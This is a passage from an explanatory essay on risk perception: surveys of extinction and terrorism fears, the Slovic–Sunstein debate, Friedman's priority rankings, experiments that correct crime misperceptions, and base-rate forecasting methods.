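Some experts rank the dangers differently. Benton (2026) reports in *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100, scientists warn* that in October 2026 a commission of 37 experts set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* ranked nuclear war and the malicious use of AI highest among 17 threats to health. The commission compared how many years of healthy life each threat could take away, not how likely it was to cause extinction.

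Few people name AI as the top global risk, but many support reducing the danger it poses. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024.

### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, about 180 people at Harvard attended a talk by Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A moderator then questioned Soares and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, written by Soares and the moderator, reports on a survey in which 89 people answered the same questions before and after the event.

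Before the talk, the median respondent already put the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity at 40–60%, and afterwards the median rose to 60–80%. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 raised them. Among the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

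People who choose to spend an evening on such a book don't represent the public well, and half the audience did not complete both surveys. The researchers also had no comparison group and did not check whether the changes lasted. The event shows that an hour of argument can change newcomers' estimates a lot, but it can't show whether the new estimates were more accurate.

The answer format probably mattered as well. People chose from seven ranges, the lowest of which was "under 5%", so someone who thought the risk was 1 in a million had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was 4%.

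The table compares median estimates of the danger from AI.

| People asked | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| American graduates, as a percentage | Extinction by 2100 | 2% |
| American graduates, as "1 in X" | Extinction by 2100 | 1 in 30 million |
| Americans in an earlier Rethink Priorities survey | Extinction by 2100 | about 15% |
| AI researchers | Extinction or disempowerment | 5% |
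| Harvard audience, before the talk | Extinction or disempowerment, if companies develop AI largely unimpeded | 40–60% |

The American public could be far too worried about human extinction or not worried enough, depending on the survey and the group of forecasters. For tornadoes or homicide, researchers can check people's worry against the number of deaths. Extinction has no measured rate, so researchers can only compare the public with forecasters, who disagree with each other.

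### Dividing money among threats

People can also misjudge what to do about these dangers when they know the probabilities. To survive, humanity has to get through every threat, so if the threats are independent,

chance of survival = s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × …

where each s is the chance of surviving one threat. Suppose there are two threats, with survival chances of 90% and 50%, and enough money to raise one of them by 10 percentage points. Spending it on the first gives 1.0 × 0.5, or 50%. Spending it on the second gives 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. The same improvement is worth more against the deadlier threat.

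*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (2025) tested how 2,072 people make decisions of this kind. They responded sensibly to how much money could reduce each risk, but they gave too little to the threats that humanity was least likely to survive. Describing the choices in terms of survival did not remove the error.

How much this error matters depends on the disputed probabilities. With the superforecasters' figures, the chance of surviving each threat is over 99%, so reducing the risk from AI by 0.01 percentage points is worth almost the same as reducing the risk from nuclear war by that amount. If the risk from AI were 70%, the reduction in AI risk would be worth more than three times as much as the reduction in nuclear risk.

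## When concern out of proportion to deaths is not a mistake

The claim that the public worries about the wrong dangers usually rests on a short argument:

1. The risk from a danger is the number of deaths to expect from it, meaning each possible death toll multiplied by its probability, all added together.
2. Public concern and public spending should be proportional to risk.
3. They are not.
4. Therefore public concern is irrational.

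Public concern about a risk is often out of proportion to the deaths it causes. Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, describes a late-1980s project in which the US Environmental Protection Agency compared the public's views with those of its own experts. The public's top health concerns included radioactive waste, nuclear accidents and hazardous waste sites, none of which the experts considered a high concern. The public ranked indoor air pollution and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, at the bottom, but the experts rated both as high. The agency noted that its budget seemed to follow the public's concerns.

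But this mismatch is irrational only if deaths are all that matters about a danger and spending should be proportional to them. Even a government that cares only about saving lives shouldn't spend in proportion to deaths. Suppose that in a small country heart disease kills 10,000 people a year and unsafe bridges kill 100. If an extra $1 million would save either one heart patient or three bridge users, the money should go to bridges.

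### Slovic's reply

Slovic argued that lay people have a richer idea of risk than experts do. Besides deaths, they weigh qualities such as dread, consent, control, fairness, the potential for catastrophe and the threat to future generations.

People can have good reasons to worry about some risks more than their death tolls alone would justify. Victims of terrorism, unlike motorcyclists, did not knowingly accept the risk. People can fit a handrail to prevent a fall, but they can't inspect a nuclear reactor, so they rely more on the government to keep reactors safe. Concern about catastrophes can be reasonable even if only the number of deaths matters, because a count taken in a quiet period can leave out most of the expected deaths from a danger like war.

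Disasters also do harm that death tolls leave out. Slovic's example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which killed nobody but led to stricter regulation, less use of reactors worldwide and more opposition to nuclear power. But much of that harm came from the public's alarm, so it isn't evidence that the alarm was justified.

### Sunstein's answer

Sunstein accepted that such qualities matter to people but doubted that they explain most disagreements with experts. Researchers had chosen the qualities and asked people to rate hazards on them. Someone who wrongly believed that pesticides kill huge numbers of people might fear pesticides for that reason, then rate them badly on everything else.

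These qualities also don't easily explain some of the rankings. On one of Slovic's lists of 90 hazards, people ranked smoking 9th and marijuana 85th, although both are voluntary. The simplest explanation is that they thought tobacco killed far more people.

Sunstein found the terms too vague as well. Driving is hardly voluntary for someone with no other way to get to work, while people can avoid many pesticides by buying different food. He suggested asking instead whether people know about a risk and how hard it is to avoid.

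Sunstein thought it reasonable to give special attention to dangers that are hard to avoid, cause unusual suffering or mainly threaten children. Much of the dispute was therefore over the factual question of whether people fear the wrong things because they misjudge how many people different dangers kill. He proposed comparing people's estimates of deaths with experts' estimates, and he thought the existing evidence, including the 1978 study of causes of death, showed that the two differed.

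### Friedman's 100 risks

Friedman (2019), in *Priorities for Preventive Action*, ran a test close to this one. He showed 3,000 Americans two risks at a time, drawn at random from a list of 100. Depending on the question, they chose the risk that had killed more Americans in the past year, that was more unfair to its victims, that the federal government had more responsibility to reduce, or that the government should spend more money on. Each person made 60 comparisons, and a risk's score on a question was the share of its comparisons in which people chose it. People had to make trade-offs because they couldn't call everything a top priority.

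The list included all 69 risks that killed at least 1,000 Americans in 2015, along with rarer dangers such as war and asteroids. The scores for deaths had a correlation of 0.82 with the logarithm of recorded deaths. The supplement to *Priorities for Preventive Action* gives the full rankings, from which these are taken:

| Risk | Rank in recorded deaths | Rank in perceived deaths | Rank in spending priority |
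|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Cancer | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Air pollution | 6 | 63 | 6 |
| Falls | 19 | 37 | 94 |
| Homicide | 28 | 9 | 15 |
| Child abuse | 55 | 29 | 4 |
| Terrorism | 73 | 51 | 3 |

People ranked cancer and heart disease first and second in priority, so their concern partly matched deaths. They ranked terrorism third, even though they thought it killed about as many Americans as bicycle accidents or tornadoes. They considered only child abuse more unfair to its victims, and only nuclear war more the government's responsibility.

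Friedman then used six of the scores, along with the type of risk, to predict spending priorities. With the other scores held equal, a risk that scored 10 points higher (out of 100) on unfairness scored about 4 points higher on priority. The figure was 3.4 points for government responsibility and only 1.1 for perceived harm, which was not statistically significant. Perceived harm alone accounted for 33% of the variation in priorities. Adding unfairness and responsibility raised this to 83%.

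People might have ranked terrorism high because they thought heavy spending was keeping it rare. To check, Friedman also asked how the government should spend an extra $1 billion, and the rankings were almost the same. He did not measure whether people believed extra money would prevent more deaths from terrorism than from falls, so the result doesn't rule out that explanation.

Friedman concludes that values explain Americans' priorities better than factual mistakes do. His survey supports this, but mistakes may matter more than its correlation of 0.82 suggests. Respondents chose the deadlier of two risks 72% of the time. Students in the 1978 study, which used different pairs, did so 71% of the time, and Sunstein cited that study as evidence of "huge blunders". The two researchers seem to have drawn opposite conclusions from similar levels of accuracy. Friedman's respondents also ranked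 terrorism, homicide and child abuse about 20 to 25 places too high by number of deaths, which is the kind of error Sunstein would expect.

Rankings also don't show how far apart people think two death tolls are. Someone who believes that cancer kills ten times as many Americans as terrorism would rank the two the same way as someone who knows that it kills thousands of times as many. People's estimates of death tolls tend to be too close together, so many of Friedman's respondents may have underestimated the gap. Correcting that error could change their priorities even if their ranking stayed the same.

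It is also not very surprising that people want the government to spend money on what they consider its responsibility. People did distinguish between the two, though, ranking nuclear war first for responsibility but 21st for spending. Friedman acknowledges that people may cite fairness to justify priorities they hold for other reasons.

Judged probability mattered more in an older survey. *Determinants of priority for risk reduction* surveyed 122 members of the Society for Risk Analysis, a professional association, and 150 non-experts about a range of risks. Their desire for action depended largely on worry, and their worry depended largely on how probable they thought the harm was. The experts gave lower probabilities. That survey asked about the chance of harm to the respondents themselves and to others, whereas Friedman asked about national deaths in the past year, which may partly explain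 the different results. Learning the correct figures would probably change some people's priorities, but is unlikely to make them proportional to deaths.

### Group values and accepted facts

On some risks, the main disagreement is within the public. In Friedman's survey, Democrats ranked climate change 6th for spending and Republicans ranked it 69th. Mental shortcuts that everyone shares can't easily explain this split.

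The legal scholar Dan Kahan, with Slovic and others, proposed that people tend to accept factual claims that suit their group's values, which they call cultural cognition. They place people on two scales, one from individual to collective solutions and the other from hierarchy to equality. Someone who favours free markets and firm authority may doubt that a factory's emissions are dangerous, because the danger would be a reason to regulate the factory.

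Sunstein replied that factual beliefs formed this way are still errors, and that a democratic government may ignore people's errors but not their values. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that worldviews affect experts' assessments too, and that a democratic government must not simply dismiss the public's views as faulty reasoning.

In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Is cultural cognition an instance of “bounded rationality”?*, Kahan reports that careful thinkers disagreed more than others about climate change, fracking and carrying concealed guns. If careless thinking caused these splits, they should have disagreed less. For *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan and colleagues tested this explanation with a tricky problem about a skin cream. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 people who used the cream got better and 80 got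 worse, while 90 who did not use it got better and 20 got worse. The cream may seem to work, but 71% of people got better with it and 82% without it.

People who were good with numbers did better on this problem. When the same figures were presented as data on whether a gun ban had reduced crime, answers split along political lines, most widely among those best with numbers. They seem to have used their skill mainly when the obvious answer was unwelcome.

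Other researchers have had trouble repeating this result. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists five studies that did not find the effect and describes the science as "hardly settled". McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook found very little partisan disagreement on a wide range of contested scientific issues, and people who reasoned better generally held more pro-science beliefs. Kahan himself found no cultural divide among Americans over artificial sweeteners or radiation from mobile phones. Group values are clearly linked to beliefs about a few politically charged risks, but it is much less certain that skilled reasoning widens the divide.

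Kahan argues that this way of thinking is rational for the individual. One person's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but the wrong opinion can lose that person friends. If everyone thinks this way, however, the country will be slow to agree on real dangers. So Sunstein is right on the narrower point that a belief about how many people a danger kills can be false even if it is useful to hold.

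### When the experts are wrong

Experts have biases too. Sunstein notes that toxicologists who work for industry are more optimistic about chemicals than those who work for governments or universities. But toxicologists disagree with each other much less than they do with the public.

Yearly deaths, which the experts in *Rating the Risks* largely went by, are also an incomplete measure of risk because they leave out pain, disability and financial loss. Friedman's respondents ranked arthritis 87th for deaths but 48th for harm, and cyberattacks 90th for deaths but 42nd for harm. Counting deaths also gives the same weight to a victim aged 25 as to one aged 85. If the younger would otherwise have lived another 55 years and the older another six, the younger loses about nine times as much life.

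Last year's deaths are a particularly poor measure of the risk of rare catastrophes. Pandemics tied for last place with asteroids and extraterrestrials in the death records Friedman used, which predate Covid, but his respondents ranked pandemics 37th for spending. Within a few years, Covid made that ranking look much wiser than a budget based on the death records.

Official reassurances are sometimes wrong. British ministers told the public for years that beef was safe despite an epidemic of mad cow disease. In March 1996 the government announced that the disease had probably spread to people. The human form has killed nearly 180 people in Britain. That is far fewer than the worst forecasts of the late 1990s, so some of the alarm that followed the announcement was also mistaken.

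People easily remember cases like this, but hardly anyone remembers the reassurances that proved right. Such cases therefore show that officials can be wrong, but not how often. A sensible person might raise an official risk estimate somewhat to allow for error, especially for a new danger, but would still start from that estimate.

### Would the correct number change anything?

One way to distinguish an error from a value is to give people the correct number and see whether their concern changes. Someone might think that terrorists kill 5,000 people a year in the United States and want more spending to stop them. In 2023, terrorists killed 16 people there. If this person learns the correct number and would then rather spend the money on something else, the original view depended on an error. If they still want the spending because they consider murder worse than an accident, their view probably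 reflects a value.

The person might also refuse to believe the figure, as cultural cognition would predict for a politically charged risk. The test then fails, because the person is still using the old number.

Concern that persists after people learn the correct number does not always reflect their values. People who are afraid of flying, for example, may know exactly how safe it is and wish they were not afraid. Asking people whether they would want others to act on the same concern can help show whether it reflects a value.

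People may be more concerned about a risk than their values justify. Falls kill about 33,000 Americans a year, by Friedman's figures. To consider terrorism equally serious based on its 16 deaths in 2023, a person would have to give each of those deaths as much weight as about 2,000 deaths from falls. Few people would accept that ratio if they saw it written down. Some might reply that a future attack could kill thousands, or that current spending prevents many attacks, but those are factual claims that need their own evidence.

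The test should also cover the drawbacks of acting. Sunstein recounts that parents in New York demanded the removal of asbestos from schools, although experts considered the risk small. When the parents learned that the work would close the schools for weeks, many turned against it. They had learned nothing new about the danger of asbestos, so a researcher who told them only the death toll might have mistaken their demand for a firm value.

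## What brings estimates closer to the record

Giving people the correct number helps only if they understand it. Small probabilities are hard to understand, so researchers have looked for clearer ways to present them.

### Clearer numbers

Natural frequencies are whole-number counts, such as "10 out of 100", that keep each small group visible as part of a larger one, as *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* describes them. They help most when someone has to combine a base rate with new evidence. Suppose that 10 in every million airline passengers are dangerous, and that a screening system flags 90% of the dangerous passengers and 1% of the harmless ones. The chance that a flagged passenger is dangerous is

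(0.9 × 0.00001) / (0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.09%

Counting passengers makes this easier to see. Out of a million, 10 are dangerous, and the system flags 9 of them. It also flags about 10,000 harmless passengers. So only 9 of the roughly 10,009 flagged passengers are dangerous, or about 1 in 1,100.

*The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* reports that in the 1995 experiments that made natural frequencies well known, 48% of people solved Bayesian problems with natural frequencies and 22% with probabilities. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students solved 45% of problems with natural frequencies and 7% with probabilities. Managers solved 39% and 20% in *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*. A meta-analysis found lower averages of 24% and 4%. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018),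 in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that many of those who failed had turned the natural frequencies back into probabilities before calculating.

These problems test whether people can combine numbers that someone has just given them. They don't show that natural frequencies would correct a mistaken belief about how many people terrorists kill.

A simpler aid is to state risks with a common denominator, which avoids the confusion that "1 in X" figures can cause. The yearly risks of death for Americans in this table come from Peace Science Digest's *Facts Change Americans’ Beliefs About the Actual Risks of Terrorism*, and the last column restates them per 10 million people.

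| Cause of death | Yearly risk | Deaths per 10 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 1 in 540 | 18,500 |
| Car accidents | 1 in 8,000 | 1,250 |
| Drowning in a bathtub | 1 in 950,000 | 11 |
| Flying | 1 in 2.9 million | 3.4 |
| Terrorism | 1 in 3.5 million | 2.9 |

The table also lets readers compare a rare risk with more familiar ones. *Putting Terror in Its Place* (Silverman, Kent and Gelpi, 2022) tested such comparisons on 1,250 Americans. Everyone read a story about a recent terrorist attack, and some also received statistics on the risk of terrorism relative to other dangers. The statistics reduced the perception of terrorism as an important national priority by 10 percentage points, and the change was still there two weeks later. When a politician or a senior officer endorsed the statistics, the drop was half as large.

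The comparisons people are shown can change their answers. Terrorism is at the bottom of the table, below bathtubs, but it would be at the top of a list that otherwise contained only shark attacks and meteorites. The very rare examples in the survey on human extinction may have lowered people's estimates. A fairer scale would include risks both larger and smaller than the one in question. Researchers could also use two different scales and check whether the answers agree.

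### Telling people the trend in crime

Most people accept a crime statistic when they see one. In *The Stability of Criminal Justice Policy Views*, Esberg, Mummolo and Westwood (2020) told some Americans that the homicide rate had fallen from 5.5 per 100,000 people in 2000 to 4.9 in 2015, while others read about a football match. In the two more representative samples, only 22% of people who had not seen the statistic knew that the rate had fallen. Across three experiments, the statistic raised the share of correct answers by 42 to 55 percentage points. Offering people 25 cents for a correct answer reduced errors by only about five points, so most people who answered wrongly seem to have believed their answers.

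People who had learned that homicide was falling did not feel noticeably safer, and they supported the death penalty and mandatory minimum sentences about as much as everyone else did. Landry (2018), in *Perceptions of Crime and Punitive Attitudes*, got a similar result with graphs of violent crime. People who wrongly thought crime had risen held much harsher views on punishment, but correcting the mistake did not soften those views.

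This may be reasonable rather than stubborn. A fall of 11% over 15 years is a weak reason to feel safe, and someone who learns of it might conclude that harsh sentences are working.

Esberg and colleagues needed much more effort to change opinions about sentencing. About 6% of people changed their view of mandatory minimum sentences when the statistic came with an invented report that most people of their own race, sex and party disagreed with them. About 14% changed it after writing an argument for the other side.

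A flyer about falling crime in Bogotá made slightly more residents say they felt safer. In *Mind the Gap* (Ardanaz, Corbacho and Ruiz-Vega, 2014), residents chose between two identical envelopes. One was empty, and the other held a flyer showing that homicides had halved in ten years and that robberies had fallen in the past two. Of those who got the flyer, 11% said they felt safer than in 2010, compared with 8% of the rest. Two to three weeks later, the figures were 18% and 13%, and 13% of the flyer group believed that robberies had fallen, compared with 11% of the rest.

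The flyer had no detectable effect on the 63% of residents who already thought robberies had risen. It mainly affected people who had thought the number of robberies was unchanged. Over half of the recipients looked at it for less than a minute. The randomisation is also in some doubt. About 40% of people picked the flyer when chance should have given about half, although the two groups looked similar in other respects.

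A much larger British trial found no change in worry. According to Straight Statistics' *Behind the headlines*, the police improvement agency showed more than 7,400 people local crime maps, information about local policing, both or neither. The four groups were about equally worried about becoming victims and equally likely to think that local crime was rising. The results may differ because Bogotá's flyer gave people good news, whereas a map of local crimes is not obviously reassuring.

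Corrections also wear off. For *Reducing Bias in Citizens' Perception of Crime Rates*, Larsen and Olsen (2020) mailed accurate burglary figures to people's homes, then surveyed 4,895 people. Misperceptions fell substantially and were still lower several weeks later, but they eventually returned. Larsen and Olsen suggest supplying the figures continually, which seems sensible because people keep hearing about individual burglaries after they receive the figures.

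### Lessons about terrorism

A university course gives people far more information than a leaflet. For *Knowing is Half the Battle*, Krause, Gustafson and colleagues (2022) asked people to rate the threat of terrorism to themselves and to the United States on a seven-point scale. One of their four studies compared 35 students on a terrorism course with 23 on its waiting list. Registration times were random, so getting a place was largely a matter of luck.

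The table shows how much lower the ratings were because of the lessons, in points on the scale.

| Lesson | Threat to oneself | Threat to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| One-semester course, compared with its waiting list | 0.61 | 1.28 |
| Courses at 11 universities, compared with other courses | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Online course, compared with other online courses | 0.14 | 0.53 (not significant) |
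| Ten-minute video, compared with a video on financial crises | 0.77 | 1.39 |
| The same lesson as a transcript | 0.37 | 0.83 |

Ten minutes of video had a larger effect than a whole course did at most of the universities. Krause and colleagues point out that some of the comparison courses also touched on terrorism, which would shrink the course's measured effect. But people who watched the video gave their ratings just afterwards, when the lesson was fresh and they could easily guess which answer it supported. There is little evidence that the effect lasts. Only six students from the waiting-list study answered again a year after the course, though their ratings were still low.

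These ratings also combine judged probability with fear, so they can't show which of the two changed. Krause and colleagues cite an experiment by Kearns, Betus and Lemieux (2019) in which facts about terrorism generally left people's beliefs unchanged.

### More context in the news, or less news

If reporters added the murder rate to stories about murders, as Ritchie suggests, readers would probably learn from it, but less than they would from the rate alone. When Esberg and colleagues put the homicide statistic in a longer article about a single crime, correct answers rose by 27.5 percentage points. That is a large increase for one added fact, but only roughly half to two-thirds of the increase in their main results. *Explaining Misperceptions of Crime* reports the same weakening. It also reports that people became less confident in their answers when a politician from their own party cast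 doubt on the official figures. In the terrorism experiment, the statistics also worked when people had just read about an attack.

Another option is to follow the news less. Italians who saw less crime news after the switch to digital television became less concerned about crime, but people who avoid news may also miss things they need to know. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Americans to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Participants became slightly happier but knew less about current events. Facebook carries much besides news, so seeing less news may not be why they became happier. Someone who already overestimates a danger might do better to read a yearly summary of the statistics than to give up the news altogether.

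### Starting from a base rate

Forecasters face a harder task than readers of crime statistics, because they have to find a suitable number themselves. The Good Judgment Project, which competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015, tested whether people could learn to do this. It gave randomly chosen volunteers about an hour of training in how to find a reference class, start from its base rate and then adjust for the particular case. Over the following year, their forecasts were roughly 10% more accurate than those of untrained volunteers. The training also covered other habits, such as averaging several estimates, so the improvement can't be attributed to base rates alone.

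This example uses invented numbers to show how the method works. Two neighbouring countries have exchanged fire across their border, and a forecaster wants to estimate the chance of a war within a year. Of 200 similar clashes in the past, 10 led to war, so the forecaster starts at 5%. Then one of the countries calls up its reserves. Governments had done this in 8 of the 10 clashes that led to war and in 38 of the 190 that did not. Of the 46 clashes with a call-up, 8 led to war, so the forecaster raises the estimate to 8/46, or about 17%.

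Now suppose the forecaster builds the reference class from memory and recalls 12 famous border clashes, 8 of which led to war and are famous largely for that reason. The starting point is now 67%. A call-up was four times as common before wars as before clashes that fizzled out (80% against 20%), so the odds rise from 2:1 to 8:1, and the forecast becomes 89%. The adjustment is the same as before and is reasonable, but it doesn't correct the error in the starting point.

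The choice of years matters too, as it does for wars and disasters. Silverman and colleagues count 3,129 deaths from terrorism on American soil from 11 September 2001 to the end of 2018, 2,889 of them on the first day. That averages about 180 deaths a year, or about 14 if the first day is left out. The risk of 1 in 3.5 million in the comparison table implies about 94 a year for a population of 330 million. An information campaign could honestly use any of these three figures.

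Training people to judge very small probabilities is still mostly a proposal. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) suggest letting forecasters practise on simulated worlds, where they can find out how well they judge chances below 1%. They also recommend checking that forecasts are consistent. For example, it is inconsistent to give a war in one region a higher probability than a war anywhere in the world.

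They would also change how tournaments score forecasts. A common method, the Brier score, is based on squared errors:

Brier score = 2 × (1 − f)²

where f is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and lower scores are better. If a disaster occurs, someone who gave it a 1% chance scores 1.960 and someone who gave it 0.1% scores 1.996, which is hardly any difference. Karger and colleagues prefer the logarithm of f, where higher scores are better. The two forecasters would then score −4.6 and −6.9, and anyone who had called the disaster impossible would score minus infinity. Forecasters would have a much stronger reason to think about whether a tiny chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000.

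### Too much reassurance

Most of these trials tried to make people less alarmed, and they can look successful even when some people end up further from the truth. Suppose the true risk of a flood is 5%, but half of a town's residents think it is 1% and the other half 20%. If a reassuring leaflet halves everyone's estimate, the average falls from 10.5% to 5.25%, very close to the true figure. But half the town now puts the risk at 0.5%, a tenth of its true level, and those residents were already the least likely to buy insurance. A leaflet that gave the actual figure could have moved both groups towards 5%.

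To detect this problem, researchers need to report results separately for people whose initial estimates were too low and those whose estimates were too high, and to measure what people do as well as how they feel. Lower fear of terrorism is an improvement only if it brings people's estimates closer to the real risk and they still take worthwhile precautions.

Reassuring people with recent figures is riskiest for dangers where rare, extreme events cause much of the harm. An accurate leaflet about recent terrorism deaths in the United States would have reassured readers on 10 September 2001, the day before attacks that killed nearly 3,000 people.

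Some scholars would penalize underestimates more than overestimates when scoring forecasts of human extinction. Karger and colleagues would rather keep the forecasts unbiased and let policymakers decide how much extra caution a catastrophe deserves. They argue that the heavier penalty would give forecasters a reason to exaggerate, and that governments would eventually stop trusting forecasters. Leaflets and news reports could follow the same principle by giving the toll of the worst year alongside that of an ordinary one.
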